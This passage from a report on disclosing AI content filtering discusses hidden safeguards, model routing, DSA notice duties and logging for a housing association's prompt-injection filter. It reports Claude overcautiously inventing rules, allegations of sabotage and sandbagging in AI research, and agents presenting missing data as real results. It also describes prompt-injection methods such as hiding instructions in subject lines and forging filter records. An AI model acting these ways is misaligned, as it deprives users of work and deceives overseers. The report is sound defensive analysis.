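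thezvi accepts this reasoning. A visible downgrade tells everyone what triggers the filter, and the developer has to widen the filter to compensate. Judged only by the answers users received, the hidden version may have been the most user-friendly choice. But thezvi considers it unacceptable because the number of affected requests is the wrong thing to minimise. In a million requests, the hidden safeguard would weaken about 300. A visible one that triggered ten times as often would affect 3,000, but everyone would know which ones. If users worried about secret weakening in 3 percent of their requests, the doubt would affect 30,000.

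The developer Ready (2026), in *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know*, describes how that doubt would work in practice. Ready trains small ranking models for a travel app. After a bad answer about one of them, Ready could not know whether Claude was confused, the problem was unsolvable or a hidden restriction had taken effect. Anthropic gave examples of frontier development but no clear boundary, and ordinary companies now use many techniques that only AI laboratories used a few years ago. (Ready also writes that the safeguard affected 0.03 percent of developers, but Anthropic's figure referred to traffic.)

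Other critics objected that Anthropic stood to benefit. Nathan Lambert, who develops open models, wrote in Interconnects that the measure seemed to be much more about Anthropic's competitive position than about safety. He asked why Anthropic had not used a visible downgrade, as it did elsewhere. Jeremy Howard of the research group Fast AI wrote on social media that Anthropic was using its best model for frontier research while sabotaging others who tried to do the same. A company can't easily answer such suspicion when it benefits from a filter and is the only one that can see what the filter does.

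The episode resembles the version of the economic model in which suspicion varies. Anthropic had disclosed the policy but not when it was applied. People who built AI systems were the most likely to trigger the safeguard and to have heard of it, so they had reason to suspect every disappointing answer.

Anthropic's claim about narrowness is plausible but hard to test. The 0.03 percent was an estimate of all requests affected, whether correctly or incorrectly. Users could not check it, and neither could the many people on social media who insisted that the real figure must have been much higher. Anthropic has not published a comparison of false-positive rates for the hidden and visible versions.

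Anthropic's later documentation suggests that a visible safeguard can become fairly precise. It lists frontier model development among the categories where the company measured "low volumes of false positives, as of September 2026", although harmless machine-learning work can still trigger the filter. The false positive rate could still be high if the category covers few requests. But three months after the apology, the company no longer described false positives in this category as a serious problem.

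The same documentation describes another way to discourage probing. Anthropic charges for refusals in this category even when the model has produced no output, so someone who sends thousands of test requests pays for them all. Because honest users also pay for mistaken refusals, Anthropic applies the charge only in the three categories where it finds few false positives, which do not include cybersecurity.

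### Safety routing in ChatGPT

OpenAI had faced a similar complaint nine months earlier. In September 2025 it began testing a system that moved some ChatGPT conversations on sensitive or emotional topics to a different model. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, said in a statement reproduced by Willison (2025) that the system routed each message separately. ChatGPT would say which model was active if the user asked.

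The Decoder reported that ChatGPT did not notify users when it switched models. Some users had identified a model called "gpt-5-chat-safety", and one of them found in a technical review that harmless personal messages often went to it. Critics found the system patronising and objected that OpenAI did not explain when or why it switched models. These tests show that users could detect the switches, but they do not show how often ChatGPT switched models or how many of the switches were mistaken.

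Telling users only when they ask preserves some secrecy, but it helps only people who already suspect something. Someone in distress who notices a colder tone may not think to ask which model is replying. The September 2025 accounts don't show how ChatGPT handles emotional messages at the end of 2026. OpenAI now documents notices for checks on biological and cybersecurity requests, but those are separate from the routing of emotional messages.

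### Suspicion five months later

In November 2026 several developers accused Claude of deliberately damaging their work. *Anthropic denies Claude secretly sabotages developers’ AI projects* (Sanjit, 2026) traces the dispute to a 24 November post by the developer Pietro Schirano that received nearly 3 million views. Schirano wrote that Claude models tried to sabotage AI research "at every stage", and released a tool that sent such work to competing models.

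Three days later, a developer known as Astropulse compared two image models trained on the same person's artwork. The one built with Claude looked worse after 24,000 training steps than the one built with Google's Gemini Neon after 4,000. According to 虎嗅网, a review of the code found that Claude had ignored an explicit instruction and that the program repeated some calculations unnecessarily. Another customer, the head of a dating company, accused Claude of secretly adding rules that overrode users' stated preferences about skin colour.

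Anthropic's Edwin Arbus replied that Claude "has not been trained to sabotage work". He attributed some of the reports to overcaution, in which Claude makes up rules for itself during a long task and then follows them too rigidly. The company had seen the same behaviour in its own work and in models without special limits on AI research. Arbus also pointed to a limit Anthropic had announced at launch. During training, it had held Claude Fable 5.2's ability in certain kinds of AI research to roughly the level of Opus 5.5.

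The evidence for deliberate damage is weak. Bad code and ignored instructions show that Claude made mistakes, but not why. A comparison of two training runs can't distinguish sabotage from ordinary errors. Some developers questioned Claude until it confessed. The software entrepreneur Drew Breunig objected that models tend to apologise under pressure even when they made a good choice, so a confession is no better evidence than the invented privacy rules in Singh's audit.

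In an experiment, Xinya Du, a professor at the University of Texas at Dallas, told Claude that its code would train a new model and that no human would review it. At first, Claude seemed to produce 25 percent fewer programs that ran faster than the standard software. Another researcher then noticed that Du had overlooked a time limit of 1,200 seconds. In a corrected test with 36 tasks, the gap shrank to 7 percent and was not statistically significant. Claude also wrote about a quarter more code. These results give no good reason to believe that Claude sabotaged its work, though they do not rule out a small effect.

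Ordinary failures can also look suspicious. Kowalski (2026) points out in *Anthropic Denies Claude Sabotages Work* that Claude Mythos 5.2 stopped without running an experiment in 63 percent of cases in Anthropic's research tests. A developer who saw the model stop and didn't know this figure might well suspect a hidden restriction.

The dispute fits the prediction that suspicion outlasts a hidden filter, but the events of June may not have caused it. Developers might have made the same accusations against a company that had never hidden anything. The complaints also went well beyond frontier model development, the only subject of the June safeguard. But the earlier decision made the denial harder to believe, because Arbus had to admit in the same post that Anthropic had secretly weakened some answers for two days in June.

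### Lessons from email and money-laundering checks

Email operators have long had to decide when to discard messages silently. Klensin's standard reserves this for cases of very high confidence. Replying to hostile mail is also risky because attackers often forge the sender's address, so a notice may go to someone who never wrote the message. An operator can avoid this by refusing a message while the sending server is still connected. The sending server then gets an error and can notify its own user.

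A housing association can use the same approach for some technical checks, such as refusing a dangerous type of attachment before accepting the email, but not for a filter inside the pipeline.

Under the UK's Proceeds of Crime Act 2002, bank staff who suspect money laundering must report it, and the bank's reporting officer passes well-founded suspicions to the National Crime Agency. Telling the customer about the report can be a crime, called tipping off, if it is likely to harm an investigation. A launderer who knew about the report could move the money or destroy evidence.

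The law combines this secrecy with time limits and a duty to inform someone who can act. If a bank asks the agency for permission to go ahead with a suspicious transaction, the agency has seven working days to refuse. If it doesn't reply in time, the bank may treat the request as approved. A refusal normally blocks the transaction for a further 31 days, although a court can extend this period.

Innocent customers under this system may still wait weeks for a payment while staff refuse to explain the delay. But a trained person has considered each report, an outside authority has received it, and the customer can see that the payment has not gone through. A filter that deletes a tenant's email provides none of these safeguards. No authority routinely receives reports of suspected prompt injections, so the association has to appoint someone of its own to receive them.

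### A procedure for deciding

The basic comparison is between the attacks that silence prevents and the losses it causes. Suppose that notices would allow *a* additional successful attacks a month, each causing damage *D*. The filter makes *w* mistakes a month, and each person affected loses an additional amount *L* because nobody told them. Silence is worthwhile only if

*a* × *D* > *w* × *L*

The housing association's filter makes about 100 mistakes a month. If notices would let one more attack succeed every ten months, *a* is 0.1, and the damage from that attack would have to exceed the loss from 1,000 unexplained removals. A leak of every tenant's personal data might be that damaging if most of those removals were only an annoyance.

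Nobody can estimate these quantities accurately, and *L* is an average. Of 100 tenants, 99 may only lose some time, while one remains in danger. The formula also assumes that the only choice is between full notice and complete silence. It is therefore better to ask the following questions about each category of content before comparing the totals:

1. **How serious is a mistake, and can anyone undo it in time?** If a wrong removal could endanger someone or make them miss an important deadline, the filter must not discard the item. A person has to see it before the harm occurs.
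2. **How precise is the filter in this category?** The operator should use the lower end of a measured range, not a supplier's average. If staff have not measured the precision, they should assume that the filter makes many mistakes.
3. **Would a notice help an opponent adapt?** Secrecy has little value if nobody is trying to defeat the filter, or if an attacker can see the result anyway.
4. **Is there another way to get the same protection?** The operator could limit the agent's access to data, restrict repeated attempts, charge for them or let a person read suspicious items.
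5. **How little secrecy would be enough?** The operator should choose the most informative option that does not defeat the filter's purpose, and set a date to reconsider it.

Complete silence is justified only when mistakes are minor or quickly corrected, precision is very high, opponents adapt, and no alternative works well enough. How precise a filter must be depends on what it filters. A filter that is right about 99 of every 100 items it blocks may be good enough for advertising but not for reports of violence.

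The hidden safeguard in Fable 5 fails this test mainly on the fourth question. It faced capable opponents who would adapt, but Anthropic was uncertain how serious the risk was, mistakes could mislead users without their knowledge, and the company already used visible fallbacks for three other categories.

Most filters that need some secrecy can use one or more of four middle options.

| Option | What the sender learns | Main weakness |
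|---|---|---|
| Coarse reason | That the system did not process the item, but not which rule applied | An attacker still learns that the attempt failed |
| Delayed notice | The decision, after a fixed period or a change to the filter | It may come too late for urgent matters |
| Notice to the operator only | Nothing | It works only if someone reads the item and acts |
| Published totals | How often the filter acts, but nothing about a particular item | It doesn't help any individual |

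These options work better in combination. An operator might alert its own staff at once, tell the sender a week later and publish the totals every quarter. If the totals included measured errors, outsiders could also challenge a claim such as Anthropic's 0.03 percent. But a general announcement without individual notices can raise suspicion among people the filter has never affected.

### Applying the procedure to the housing association

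The procedure gives different answers for violent content and for suspected prompt injections.

A filter for violent content is likely to make mistakes, and a mistake could leave a tenant in danger before anyone corrects it. Keeping the filtering secret has almost no benefit, because violent language doesn't make the agent leak data, and someone who sends abuse to a housing officer gains little by learning that a filter detected it.

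The association should therefore stop discarding these emails. The filter can still keep them from the agent, but it should send them straight to a housing officer, marked as urgent. The tenant does not need a notice that the filter acted if the officer receives the email as quickly as any other urgent report. If the tenant writes on Friday evening and the officer will not see the email until Monday, the tenant needs to know about the delay that evening.

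Suspected prompt injections are harder to decide because a successful attack could expose every tenant's personal data, and a leak can't be undone. A detailed notice could also help attackers adapt. The association is therefore right to keep these emails away from the agent immediately and not to tell the sender which rule applied.

But the filter isn't precise enough to discard them. In the earlier example, only 19 of the 119 emails it removed each month were attacks. The association can hold the emails in a separate folder and alert an officer, who reads them without letting the agent act on them. At two minutes each, reading 119 emails takes about four hours a month. Even the 289 emails removed during the criminal campaign would take less than ten hours.

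If the officer finds a legitimate email, it goes back into the normal process on the same day. If nobody has read it by the end of the next working day, the association sends the sender a short message saying that it has not yet dealt with the email and giving a telephone number for urgent matters. The association can send the same message when an email is late for any other reason, so an attacker who receives it learns very little about the filter. The association should limit how many of these messages it sends to one address, in case an attacker has forged the address.

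The association can also be more open about what it filters if the agent's permissions are narrow. If the agent can read only the file of the tenant whose email it is handling, a successful attack exposes one person's data instead of everyone's, so secrecy is less valuable.

The filter can still reasonably discard exact copies of an attack without any notice once an officer has confirmed the attack. If a criminal sends the same message 180 times, the filter can discard the other 179 and count them in the association's published totals. The rule must apply only when the entire email is identical, because a tenant who forwards the message to ask whether it is genuine sends almost the same text and needs an answer.

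## Writing the notice and choosing who receives it

Most research on notices comes from Reddit, where volunteer moderators remove posts and often leave a comment explaining why. Researchers have asked whether an explanation makes people follow the rules or accept the decision. The tenant who reported threats has broken no rule and mainly needs to know to seek help another way. The research is therefore more useful for wording a notice than for deciding whether to send one.

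### Evidence on explanations

In 2019 Jhaver and colleagues surveyed 907 Reddit users whose posts moderators had removed. Of these users, 18 percent considered the removal appropriate, 37 percent did not understand why it happened and 29 percent were frustrated, according to *Who Should Set the Standards?* (2025), a study of Arabic posts censored on Facebook. Users who knew the rules or had received an explanation were more likely to call the decision fair. The finding doesn't prove that explanations caused the difference, because communities that explain their decisions may also make better ones.

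A second 2019 study, by Jhaver, Bruckman and Gilbert, used a sample of 32 million Reddit posts and found that users who received an explanation were less likely to have later posts removed. *Throwaway Accounts and Moderation on Reddit* (2025) cites this result in support of more transparency. Whether a person or a bot wrote the explanation made no significant difference. This study also shows only a correlation, since moderators may choose to explain themselves to the users who seem most willing to learn.

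Experiments avoid this problem by choosing at random who sees which message. Gonçalves and colleagues (2023) tested deletion messages on 2,870 people in the United States, the Netherlands and Portugal. Sending people to general community guidelines made the decision seem less fair, according to the review of earlier work in *Who, Why, and How* (Zhou, Young and colleagues, 2026). *Content Moderation Justice and Fairness on Social Media* (Cai, Patel and colleagues, 2024) cites other work in which explanations increased perceived fairness. These findings are about how fair a decision seems, and people who think it was fair may still not know what to do next.

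The largest recent study is again observational. Zhou and colleagues followed 9.3 million Reddit users through 11.8 million removals between 2021 and 2025. They sorted moderators by username into bots, shared team accounts and personal accounts, then estimated how likely each user was to withdraw, keep breaking rules or comply.

Users moderated by a bot complied most. Their probability of withdrawing was, on average, 8.5 percentage points lower than that of users messaged by a team account, and 7.2 points lower than that of users messaged by a personal account. The three groups hardly differed in persistent rule-breaking. The researchers suggest that people take a bot's message less personally, and that a team account makes an appeal feel impossible because no identifiable person made the decision. Another explanation is that bots handle simpler cases. The gap remained within each broad type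 of violation, but cases within a type can still differ.

The study can't show whether a notice is better than silence, because the researchers used the explanations to identify removals, so everyone in the data had received an explanation. The researchers also counted people as compliant if they kept posting and were not often moderated again, including people who had learned to evade the filter.

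Longer explanations were associated with more persistent rule-breaking after harmful posts, and logically argued explanations were associated with less after formatting mistakes. Only 33 of 480 such combinations of wording and circumstances remained significant after correction for chance findings. This evidence is weak, but it fits the common-sense advice to keep notices short and give a reason the recipient can act on. An automated notice is not necessarily a disadvantage, but it should name someone the recipient can contact.

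### What Article 17 requires

EU law leaves less choice to hosting services, which store content for the people who supply it. Article 17 of the Digital Services Act applies when a service restricts content on the grounds that the content is illegal or breaks the service's terms. The English text in Prighter's *Chapter 3 (Art. 11 — 48)* lists "demoting content" alongside removing it and blocking access to it. The article also covers stopped payments and suspended accounts.

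The service must send a statement of reasons containing at least:

- the type of restriction and, where relevant, where it applies and for how long
- the facts behind the decision, including whether it followed a report from someone else
- any use of automation to find the content or take the decision
- the law or contract term the service relies on, and why the content breaches it
- the ways to contest the decision, including complaints, dispute settlement and the courts

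The statement must be as precise and specific as reasonably possible, and clear enough for the person to use those remedies. The duty applies from the date of the restriction at the latest, if the service has the person's electronic contact details.

Article 17's exception for deceptive, high-volume commercial content covers bulk spam. Leerssen (2024), in *The DSA's first shadow banning case*, finds one other limited exception, for law enforcement, and no general exception for notices that are expensive or might help an attacker. A single post with hidden instructions for AI agents is not high-volume commercial content, so a platform that hides it would probably owe its author a statement. Article 17 is therefore stricter than the previous section's procedure for deciding when to withhold notice.

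### Court rulings on shadowbanning

In October 2023, Danny Mekić, a Dutch legal academic and privacy activist, used X to criticise an EU plan to scan private messages for child abuse material. Two days later, another user reported that Mekić's account had become hard to find. X had removed it from search suggestions and results and stopped showing its posts to people who did not follow it. X's automated system had wrongly classified the criticism as possible child sexual exploitation.

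Mekić sued in a European procedure for claims of up to €5,000, without a lawyer. Rechtbank Amsterdam (2024), the district court, compared X's three messages with Article 17:

- An automatic reply on 15 October promised a review but did not reveal that any restriction existed.
- A message of 14 November described X's detection systems in general terms. X could not prove that Mekić had received it, and the court considered it too general in any case.
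- A lawyers' letter of 12 January 2024 identified the post and reported that X had lifted the restriction, but did not explain its extent or how to contest it.

X argued that it had restricted a whole account rather than specific content. The court replied that hiding an account also hides its posts. X also called individual notices disproportionate given the number of posts on the platform, but the court expected more effort from a large platform. Leerssen adds that Article 17 requires a platform to send the statement on its own initiative, not after repeated requests from the user.

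The court found that X had breached Article 17 but refused to formally declare the breach, because Mekić now knew the reason and had not claimed any harm from the missing statement. Golunova (2024), in *District Court of Amsterdam rules that X has violated the DSA*, reports that the court declared a violation, but the only declaration in its order concerns X's breach of contract. The $1.87 in compensation, about six days of Mekić's subscription, was also for the breach of contract. The court ordered X to give Mekić an effective point of contact, with a penalty of €100 for each day it failed to do so.

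At the hearing, X complained that the small-claims procedure allowed no appeal. The appeal ruling of April 2026 came in a parallel case about Mekić's right to see the personal data X held. X must grant access or pay €4,000 a day, according to MLex's *X must grant user access to his own data* (2026). Van Bruggen, the Dutch state secretary for justice, told parliament in *Antwoorden Kamervragen over de rechtelijke uitspraak* (2026) that the ruling applied existing law without reinterpreting it.

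The appeal ruling is still useful to anyone writing a notice because the judges read X's internal moderation notes and considered what an attacker could learn from each part. ICTRecht's *Data & Privacy Case Law Blog* (2026) reports that X's general warnings about circumvention did not justify hiding its content labels or spam-filter labels. X could withhold staff names and the exact times of automated actions, since those times might show bots how quickly its systems react, and the date was enough for Mekić. An operator can likewise give the date and type of decision without giving the time to the second.

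A court in Ghent awarded much more in a case against Meta. Leerssen reports that Tom Vandendriessche, a Belgian member of the European Parliament, received €27,279 for wrongful and undisclosed restrictions. The events predated the Digital Services Act, so the court relied on EU data-protection law. According to IRIS Merlin (2025), it held the automated decisions unlawful and ruled that mentioning "automated processing" in a privacy policy was not sufficient notice. BDK Advokati's *Recent judicial scrutiny of the shadow banning practices* adds that Meta had not explained the logic or the expected consequences of the decisions. Because the restrictions were also wrongful, the award doesn't show how much a court would grant for secrecy alone.

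Techdirt's *DSA Ruling* (2024) objects that the Amsterdam decision forces sites to explain themselves to trolls and effectively outlaws shadowbanning. Apart from the exceptions, that is a fair reading of the decision for platforms in the EU. Leerssen shares some of the concern about cost and evasion but considers it mostly theoretical while major platforms often fail to send the required statements. Both can be right, since a duty to explain that helps some trolls may also be the only way for someone like Mekić to learn about a mistake.

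### AI assistants under the Act

On 31 August 2026 the European Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large online search engine (The Irish Times, *ChatGPT faces tougher rules under EU online safety regime*, 2026). The threshold is 45 million monthly users in the EU, according to the law firm Slaughter and May, and ChatGPT's search function has 159.1 million. From January 2027 OpenAI must assess and reduce the service's risks to society, pay for independent audits and give researchers access to data. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, consider it an open question whether the designation also covers ordinary chat without a web search.

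The designation doesn't give everyone whose content ChatGPT filters a right to a statement of reasons. EU Monitor's *Legal provisions of COM(2020)825* defines an online platform as a hosting service, but a search engine only as an "intermediary service". Article 17 applies to hosting services. A website owner whose page ChatGPT leaves out of an answer usually hasn't asked OpenAI to store anything, so it is hard to see how the article would apply. It might apply to other functions, such as letting users publish content through an assistant.

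It is also unclear whether individuals can sue over breaches of the Act. In *Digital Services Act*, Peers (2026) wrote in October that case law had not yet clarified this, although the Amsterdam court let Mekić sue. Article 17 gives the tenant no right to a notice, since the housing association receives emails for its own use and is not hosting them for tenants. The association therefore has to set its own standard, and Article 17 is a good starting point.

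### What a notice should contain

A useful notice answers six questions. The table compares them with Article 17 and with the signals from AI interfaces described in earlier sections.

| Question | Article 17 | Current AI interfaces |
|---|---|---|
| Was something filtered? | Required, with the type of restriction | Usually, but often in a code that only software reads |
| Which item? | Implied, since the statement concerns particular content | Claude's refusal fields do not identify the passage |
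| By whose rule? | The law or contract term, with reasons | A category at best; OpenAI uses one code for all suspicious cybersecurity activity |
| Did a machine decide? | Required where automation played a part | Implied, because the signal comes from an automatic check |
| What still works? | Only the scope and duration of the restriction | Claude names the replacement model after a handover |
| How can someone contest it? | Required | The codes give no route; only five of 14 creative tools clearly described an appeal in their policies |

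These signals are adequate for a programmer who needs to know why a request failed, but they are poor notices for anyone else, so an operator can't simply display them. A housing officer who saw "Refusal, category: cyber" would know that something had gone wrong with the day's summary, but not which of 20 emails had caused it or whether the summary included the other 19.

The operator can supply much of the missing information itself. If the provider refuses a batch of 20 emails, the software can submit them one at a time to find the email responsible, then summarise the rest and flag that one for the officer to read. The extra requests cost more money. The software should stop after one pass so that it doesn't keep probing the filter.

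The tenant most needs to know that they can still telephone, visit the office or write to a named officer, but Article 17 barely covers such alternatives. If a notice included only one of the two, a telephone number would be more useful to the tenant than an exact legal reason.

### Different notices for different recipients

On a social network, the author of a hidden post is also the account holder, so one notice is enough. But an agent's filter can affect people who have no contact with one another, and each needs different information.

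| Recipient | What to tell them | What to leave out |
|---|---|---|
| The agent | That a filter withheld an item, the item's reference number, and what to report | Anything the sender wrote, including the subject line |
| The user, here the housing officer | That the answer is incomplete, what is missing and where to read it | Scores and technical codes |
| The operator's technical staff | The rule, score, filter version and route | Private content they do not need |
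| The third-party author, here the tenant | Whether someone will deal with the message, by when, and how else to get help | Details that would help an attacker |

The software should write the agent's notice from fixed phrases and its own reference numbers. The notice must not include the sender's words, because they may contain the attack. For example, a criminal could put instructions in the subject line, and a notice that quoted it would carry them past the filter.

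The operator is responsible for telling the tenant. The provider may have made the decision, but it has no relationship with the tenant and may not know that the text came from an email. If each assumes that the other is sending the notice, the tenant won't receive one. The inventory of filters should therefore name the person or component that passes on each signal.

Owners of filtered web pages are harder to reach. An operator that repeatedly drops pages from one site could write to the contact address published there, but it can't reasonably write to the owner of every page an agent skips. It can tell the user that a page was skipped, and the user may open the page and judge it. This doesn't satisfy the owner's right to be heard, but it makes it more likely that someone notices a mistake.

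Notices can also disappear when one agent passes its work to another. Suppose one agent summarises each day's email and a second writes a weekly report from the summaries. If the first records that a filter withheld one email and the second drops that line as unimportant, the head of housing receives a report that looks complete. The software should pass on the number of withheld items separately from the text, so that no model can edit it out.

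### A marker in place of the missing item

When a filter removes an item from a list, it can leave a marker in the item's place or leave no trace. Suppose an officer asks an agent whether anyone has reported threats, and the filter has removed one of the 20 emails the agent was given. Without a marker, the agent may wrongly say no. With a marker, it can answer that none of the 19 emails it read mentions threats and that the officer should check the one it could not read.

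Singh's audit gives good reason to expect an explicit marker to help. Agents in the audit often presented missing data as a real result, and a marker removes the ambiguity behind many of those answers. However, the audit did not test markers, and an agent might ignore one or embellish the reason it gives, so the operator should test for both with marked items.

The internet already has machine-readable signals of this kind. When a website can't show a page because of a legal demand, it can return status code 451 instead of 404, "not found". Bray's 2016 standard, *An HTTP Status Code to Report Legal Obstacles*, recommends that the response explain who made the demand and under what law. The response can also include a link identifying who is blocking the page, since that may not be the party that demanded it. When an operator in an agent pipeline applies a provider's rule, the notice likewise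 needs to distinguish the operator from the provider.

The domain name system (DNS), which translates web addresses into numbers, has more detailed codes. The 2020 standard *Extended DNS Errors*, by Kumari and colleagues, includes:

- Blocked: the server's operator has put the address on a blocklist under its own policy.
- Censored: someone other than the operator required the block.
- Filtered: the client asked the operator to filter such addresses.
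- Forged Answer: the server has substituted a different answer for policy reasons.

The first three codes show whose rule applied and therefore where to complain. The fourth covers a case similar to a filter that rewrites a document or hands a request to another model. These codes work only if the operator chooses to send them, and a dishonest operator can send the wrong code or none.

A marker for the housing association's agent could look like this:

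```
status: withheld
item: M-20902 (1 of 20 emails)
applied_by: housing association email filter
rule_owner: housing association
reason: possible hidden instructions
decided_by: software
still_available: to housing officers, in the held-mail folder
to_contest: officer can release the email
tell_user: yes
```

The software must deliver this record separately from the emails. Otherwise an attacker could write an email that imitates the record and adds a line telling the agent to forward other messages. The agent should treat the record as information and should not be able to release the withheld email.

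### How notices fail

People stop reading notices if they receive too many. In the two-stage filter that Cunningham and colleagues tested, the first stage flagged one request in 18, but the final decisions affected only one in 2,000. An operator should therefore send notices about final decisions, not intermediate flags, unless a check causes a noticeable delay. It can also group minor cases. The association's filter removes about six emails per working day, which fit in one daily list, but a possible threat of violence needs its own alert.

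People who receive a vague notice learn that they have lost something but have to guess why, much like the creators who tried different hashtags. An interviewee in *Content Moderation Futures* (2025) described TikTok's message as "This content was removed because of a Community Guidelines violation", followed by an appeal button with no indication of what happens next. Even an operator that deliberately withholds the reason should identify the item and the next step.

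A wrong reason can be worse than a vague one. X's general message to Mekić, for example, associated a political opinion with child sexual exploitation. A notice should describe what the filter did. "Our software flagged this email as a possible threat" is accurate even if the flag was a mistake, while "you sent a threatening email" accuses the author. The reason should come from the filter's output. If the output doesn't include one, the notice should say the reason is unknown, because an agent asked to supply a reason may invent it.

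Notices can also disclose private information. A notice that quotes the neighbour's threats might appear on the lock screen of a phone the tenant shares with family. If the sender's address was forged, the details could go to a stranger. Article 17 limits a similar risk by letting a platform identify the person who reported a post only when strictly necessary. The association can refer to a tenant's email by its date and reference number, without repeating the subject or contents.

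Criminals may imitate the notices too, and a message that reads "we have held your email, click here to release it" is an obvious one to copy. The association should leave links and attachments out of its notices, never ask for a password, and give a telephone number that tenants can also find on its website and their rent statements.

### Notices for the housing association

The following drafts apply the association's policy from the previous section. If the filter finds violent language, it sends the email straight to an officer with an alert:

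> Email M-20817 needs urgent attention because it may involve threats. It arrived on Friday 6 March at 18:12, and nobody has replied yet. Our filter found violent language in the email and sent it to you instead of the agent. The sender may be reporting threats made by someone else. Please open the email and record what you do.

The fourth sentence is there because the word "threats" might lead a hurried officer to treat the tenant as the aggressor. If no officer is on duty, the tenant receives a message that evening:

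> We have received your email of Friday 6 March. Nobody has dealt with it yet, and our office reopens on Monday at 9:00. If you are in danger now, call 999. If you need us before Monday, call 01632 960100. Your reference is M-20817.

This message doesn't mention the filter, although that is the first item on the list of contents. The omission is acceptable because the association has not rejected the email, and the tenant learns the important fact that nobody has acted on it. The same wording works for any email that arrives out of hours and, with the date and opening time changed, for a suspected prompt injection that no officer has read in time.

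When the agent summarises a day on which the filter has held an email, the officer sees this above the summary:

> This summary covers 19 of today's 20 emails. Our security filter held M-20902 because it may contain hidden instructions for the agent. The agent has not read it. You can read it in the held-mail folder and release it if it is genuine.

The software should use the marker to insert these lines itself, so that they appear even if the agent doesn't mention the missing email. If the provider's filter caused a switch to another model, the software can add a sentence naming the model that wrote the summary.

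If an officer later finds that the filter delayed a genuine email, the tenant should receive a full explanation:

> Our security software held your email of Friday 6 March, reference M-20902, until Wednesday 11 March. It automatically treated the email as a possible attack on our systems, under our own security rules. This was a mistake. Leila Shah, a housing officer, has now read your email and will call you today. You can keep emailing us as usual. If the delay caused you a problem, or you are unhappy with how we handled it, you can call Leila on 01632 960100.

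This notice answers all six questions. It can safely be more open at this stage because a person has confirmed that the email was genuine, and the explanation still doesn't reveal which words triggered the filter.

Before using the messages, the association should show them to a few tenants, including some who read little English, and ask each what they would do next. If a tenant would wait for a reply about an urgent problem, they have misunderstood the out-of-hours message, and the association needs to rewrite it.

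## Keeping records that let a decision be reconstructed

An officer can write that last notice only if someone can find out, days later, what the filter did to the email and why. By then the association may have updated the filter, and the staff on duty that evening may remember nothing. The association therefore needs a log in which software records an entry each time a filter acts.

### What to record

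The table shows an invented entry for the tenant who reported threats. In this example, the association still has its original policy of removing violent emails, and an officer finds the mistake three weeks later.

| Field | Entry for the tenant's email | Why a reviewer needs it |
|---|---|---|
| Time | 2026-03-06T18:12:09Z | To put events in order |
| Trace, run and step | Trace 8c41e7, run 5520, step 2 | To find other records about the same email |
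| Item and content | M-20817, encrypted copy until 4 June 2026 | To read what the filter read |
| Source | Outside email from a tenant's address | To see whose messages the filter removes most |
| Filter and version | Violence filter 3.2, settings of 17 February | To repeat the decision |
| Rule or category | Threat of violence | To know what the filter thought it had found |
| Score and threshold | 0.91, acts at 0.80 | To tell a close call from a confident mistake |
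| Action | Dropped, pipeline continued | To know what the recipient lost |
| Model that answered | None for this email | To find answers from a weaker model |
| Notice | None | To know who still needs telling |
| Later review | 27 March, officer 14: mistake, tenant was quoting threats, email restored | To correct the error count and the filter |

The Z after the time stands for UTC, the world's reference time. If two computers' clocks differ by a minute, the agent may appear to have read an email before the filter removed it. CEN-CENELEC's *prEN ISO/IEC 24970* (2025), a draft standard for AI logs, therefore requires timestamps precise enough for the type of event.

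When a filter evaluates a sequence of actions, the record must identify the run and step. *AgentTrust* (Yang, 2026) describes a filter for tool calls that looks for chains of steps that seem harmless individually, such as reading a file of passwords, encoding it and sending it to an outside address. A reviewer who saw only the last step could not tell why the filter flagged it. The filter holds each session's history in memory, so an operator would have to save the earlier steps to check the decision later.

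The recorded version has to cover the settings as well as the program. AgentTrust, for example, has 170 rules that users can edit, and changing one can change a decision even when the software stays the same.

"None" in the notice field shows that nobody sent a notice, whereas a blank could also mean that nobody recorded one. The officer adds the review at the end and leaves the original fields unchanged, so a later reader can still see that the filter assigned high confidence to a wrong decision.

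### Why the filter has to write the entry

The agent can't write this entry because it never saw the email. Even when it has seen an item, it may invent a reason for missing data, and an attacker could email it instructions to record something false. The filter can write the entry because it has the rule, score and version when it acts.

AgentTrust produces a report on every tool call before the call runs, including the calls it allows. Each report contains a verdict (allow, warn, block or review), a confidence level and an explanation. The lists of broken rules, risk factors and suspicious sequences are required, so a programmer can't leave them out to save time.

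However, AgentTrust runs in the same environment as the agent, and Yang excludes attackers who already control that environment. An operator concerned about such attackers should send the entries to a separate store that the agent cannot access and where the filter can add entries but not change them.

A filter can crash after removing an email but before logging the removal, so it should remove an email only once the log confirms that the entry is saved. If the log is full or unavailable, the email goes to the held-mail folder. The components before and after the filter should also keep their own counts of the emails they handle. If 20 emails enter the filter and 19 leave it, the log should contain one removal, and if it contains none, staff know that an email is missing.

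### Joining records from several companies

The email host, the association and the model provider each keep their own logs with their own numbering. A trace identifier is a number that software assigns to a piece of work when it begins and passes along with the work. If every component records this number in its log entries, a reviewer can collect the entries with one search. The World Wide Web Consortium's Trace Context standard defines a common way to pass this number between web services.

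A provider might not store a number that comes from a customer, but it can return its own request number. The association should record both numbers in the same entry so that it can quote the provider's number when it asks about a decision. If a single request contained 20 emails, the entry has to list all 20, or nobody can connect the refusal with the tenant.

A long conversation with an AI model also needs an identifier. When later turns in a conversation with Claude go straight to the second model after a fallback, UK AISI's Inspect records the switch with an empty list of handovers, because no model declined anything in those turns. To explain the switch, a reviewer has to find the earlier turn that contains the original refusal.

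Identifiers should be random numbers, because a name or an email address would be shared with every company in the chain. They work only while both companies still have their records. If the provider deletes its entries after 30 days, its request number can't be matched to an entry after that.

### When the provider keeps the score

Suppose the association reads the 119 emails its filter removed in a month and compares them with their scores. It finds that 100 were legitimate, and that raising the threshold from 0.80 to 0.85 would have let through 70 of those and only one of the 19 attacks it had caught. Precision would have risen from 16 to 38 percent, and the share of attacks caught would have fallen from 95 to 90 percent. The association might still keep the lower threshold, since one attack could do great damage, but the records would let it weigh that risk against the number of legitimate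 emails lost.

If a provider ran the filter and returned only a category, the association could not tell close calls from confident mistakes. It could keep the filter, switch it off if the provider allowed that, or guess which decisions were which.

The details that UK AISI lists for Anthropic's refusals include categories and an explanation but no score or threshold. A missing category can make Inspect's cost estimate lower than the bill. Anthropic's charge for a refusal without output depends on the category, but Inspect doesn't receive the category when a fallback model answers, so it leaves the charge out.

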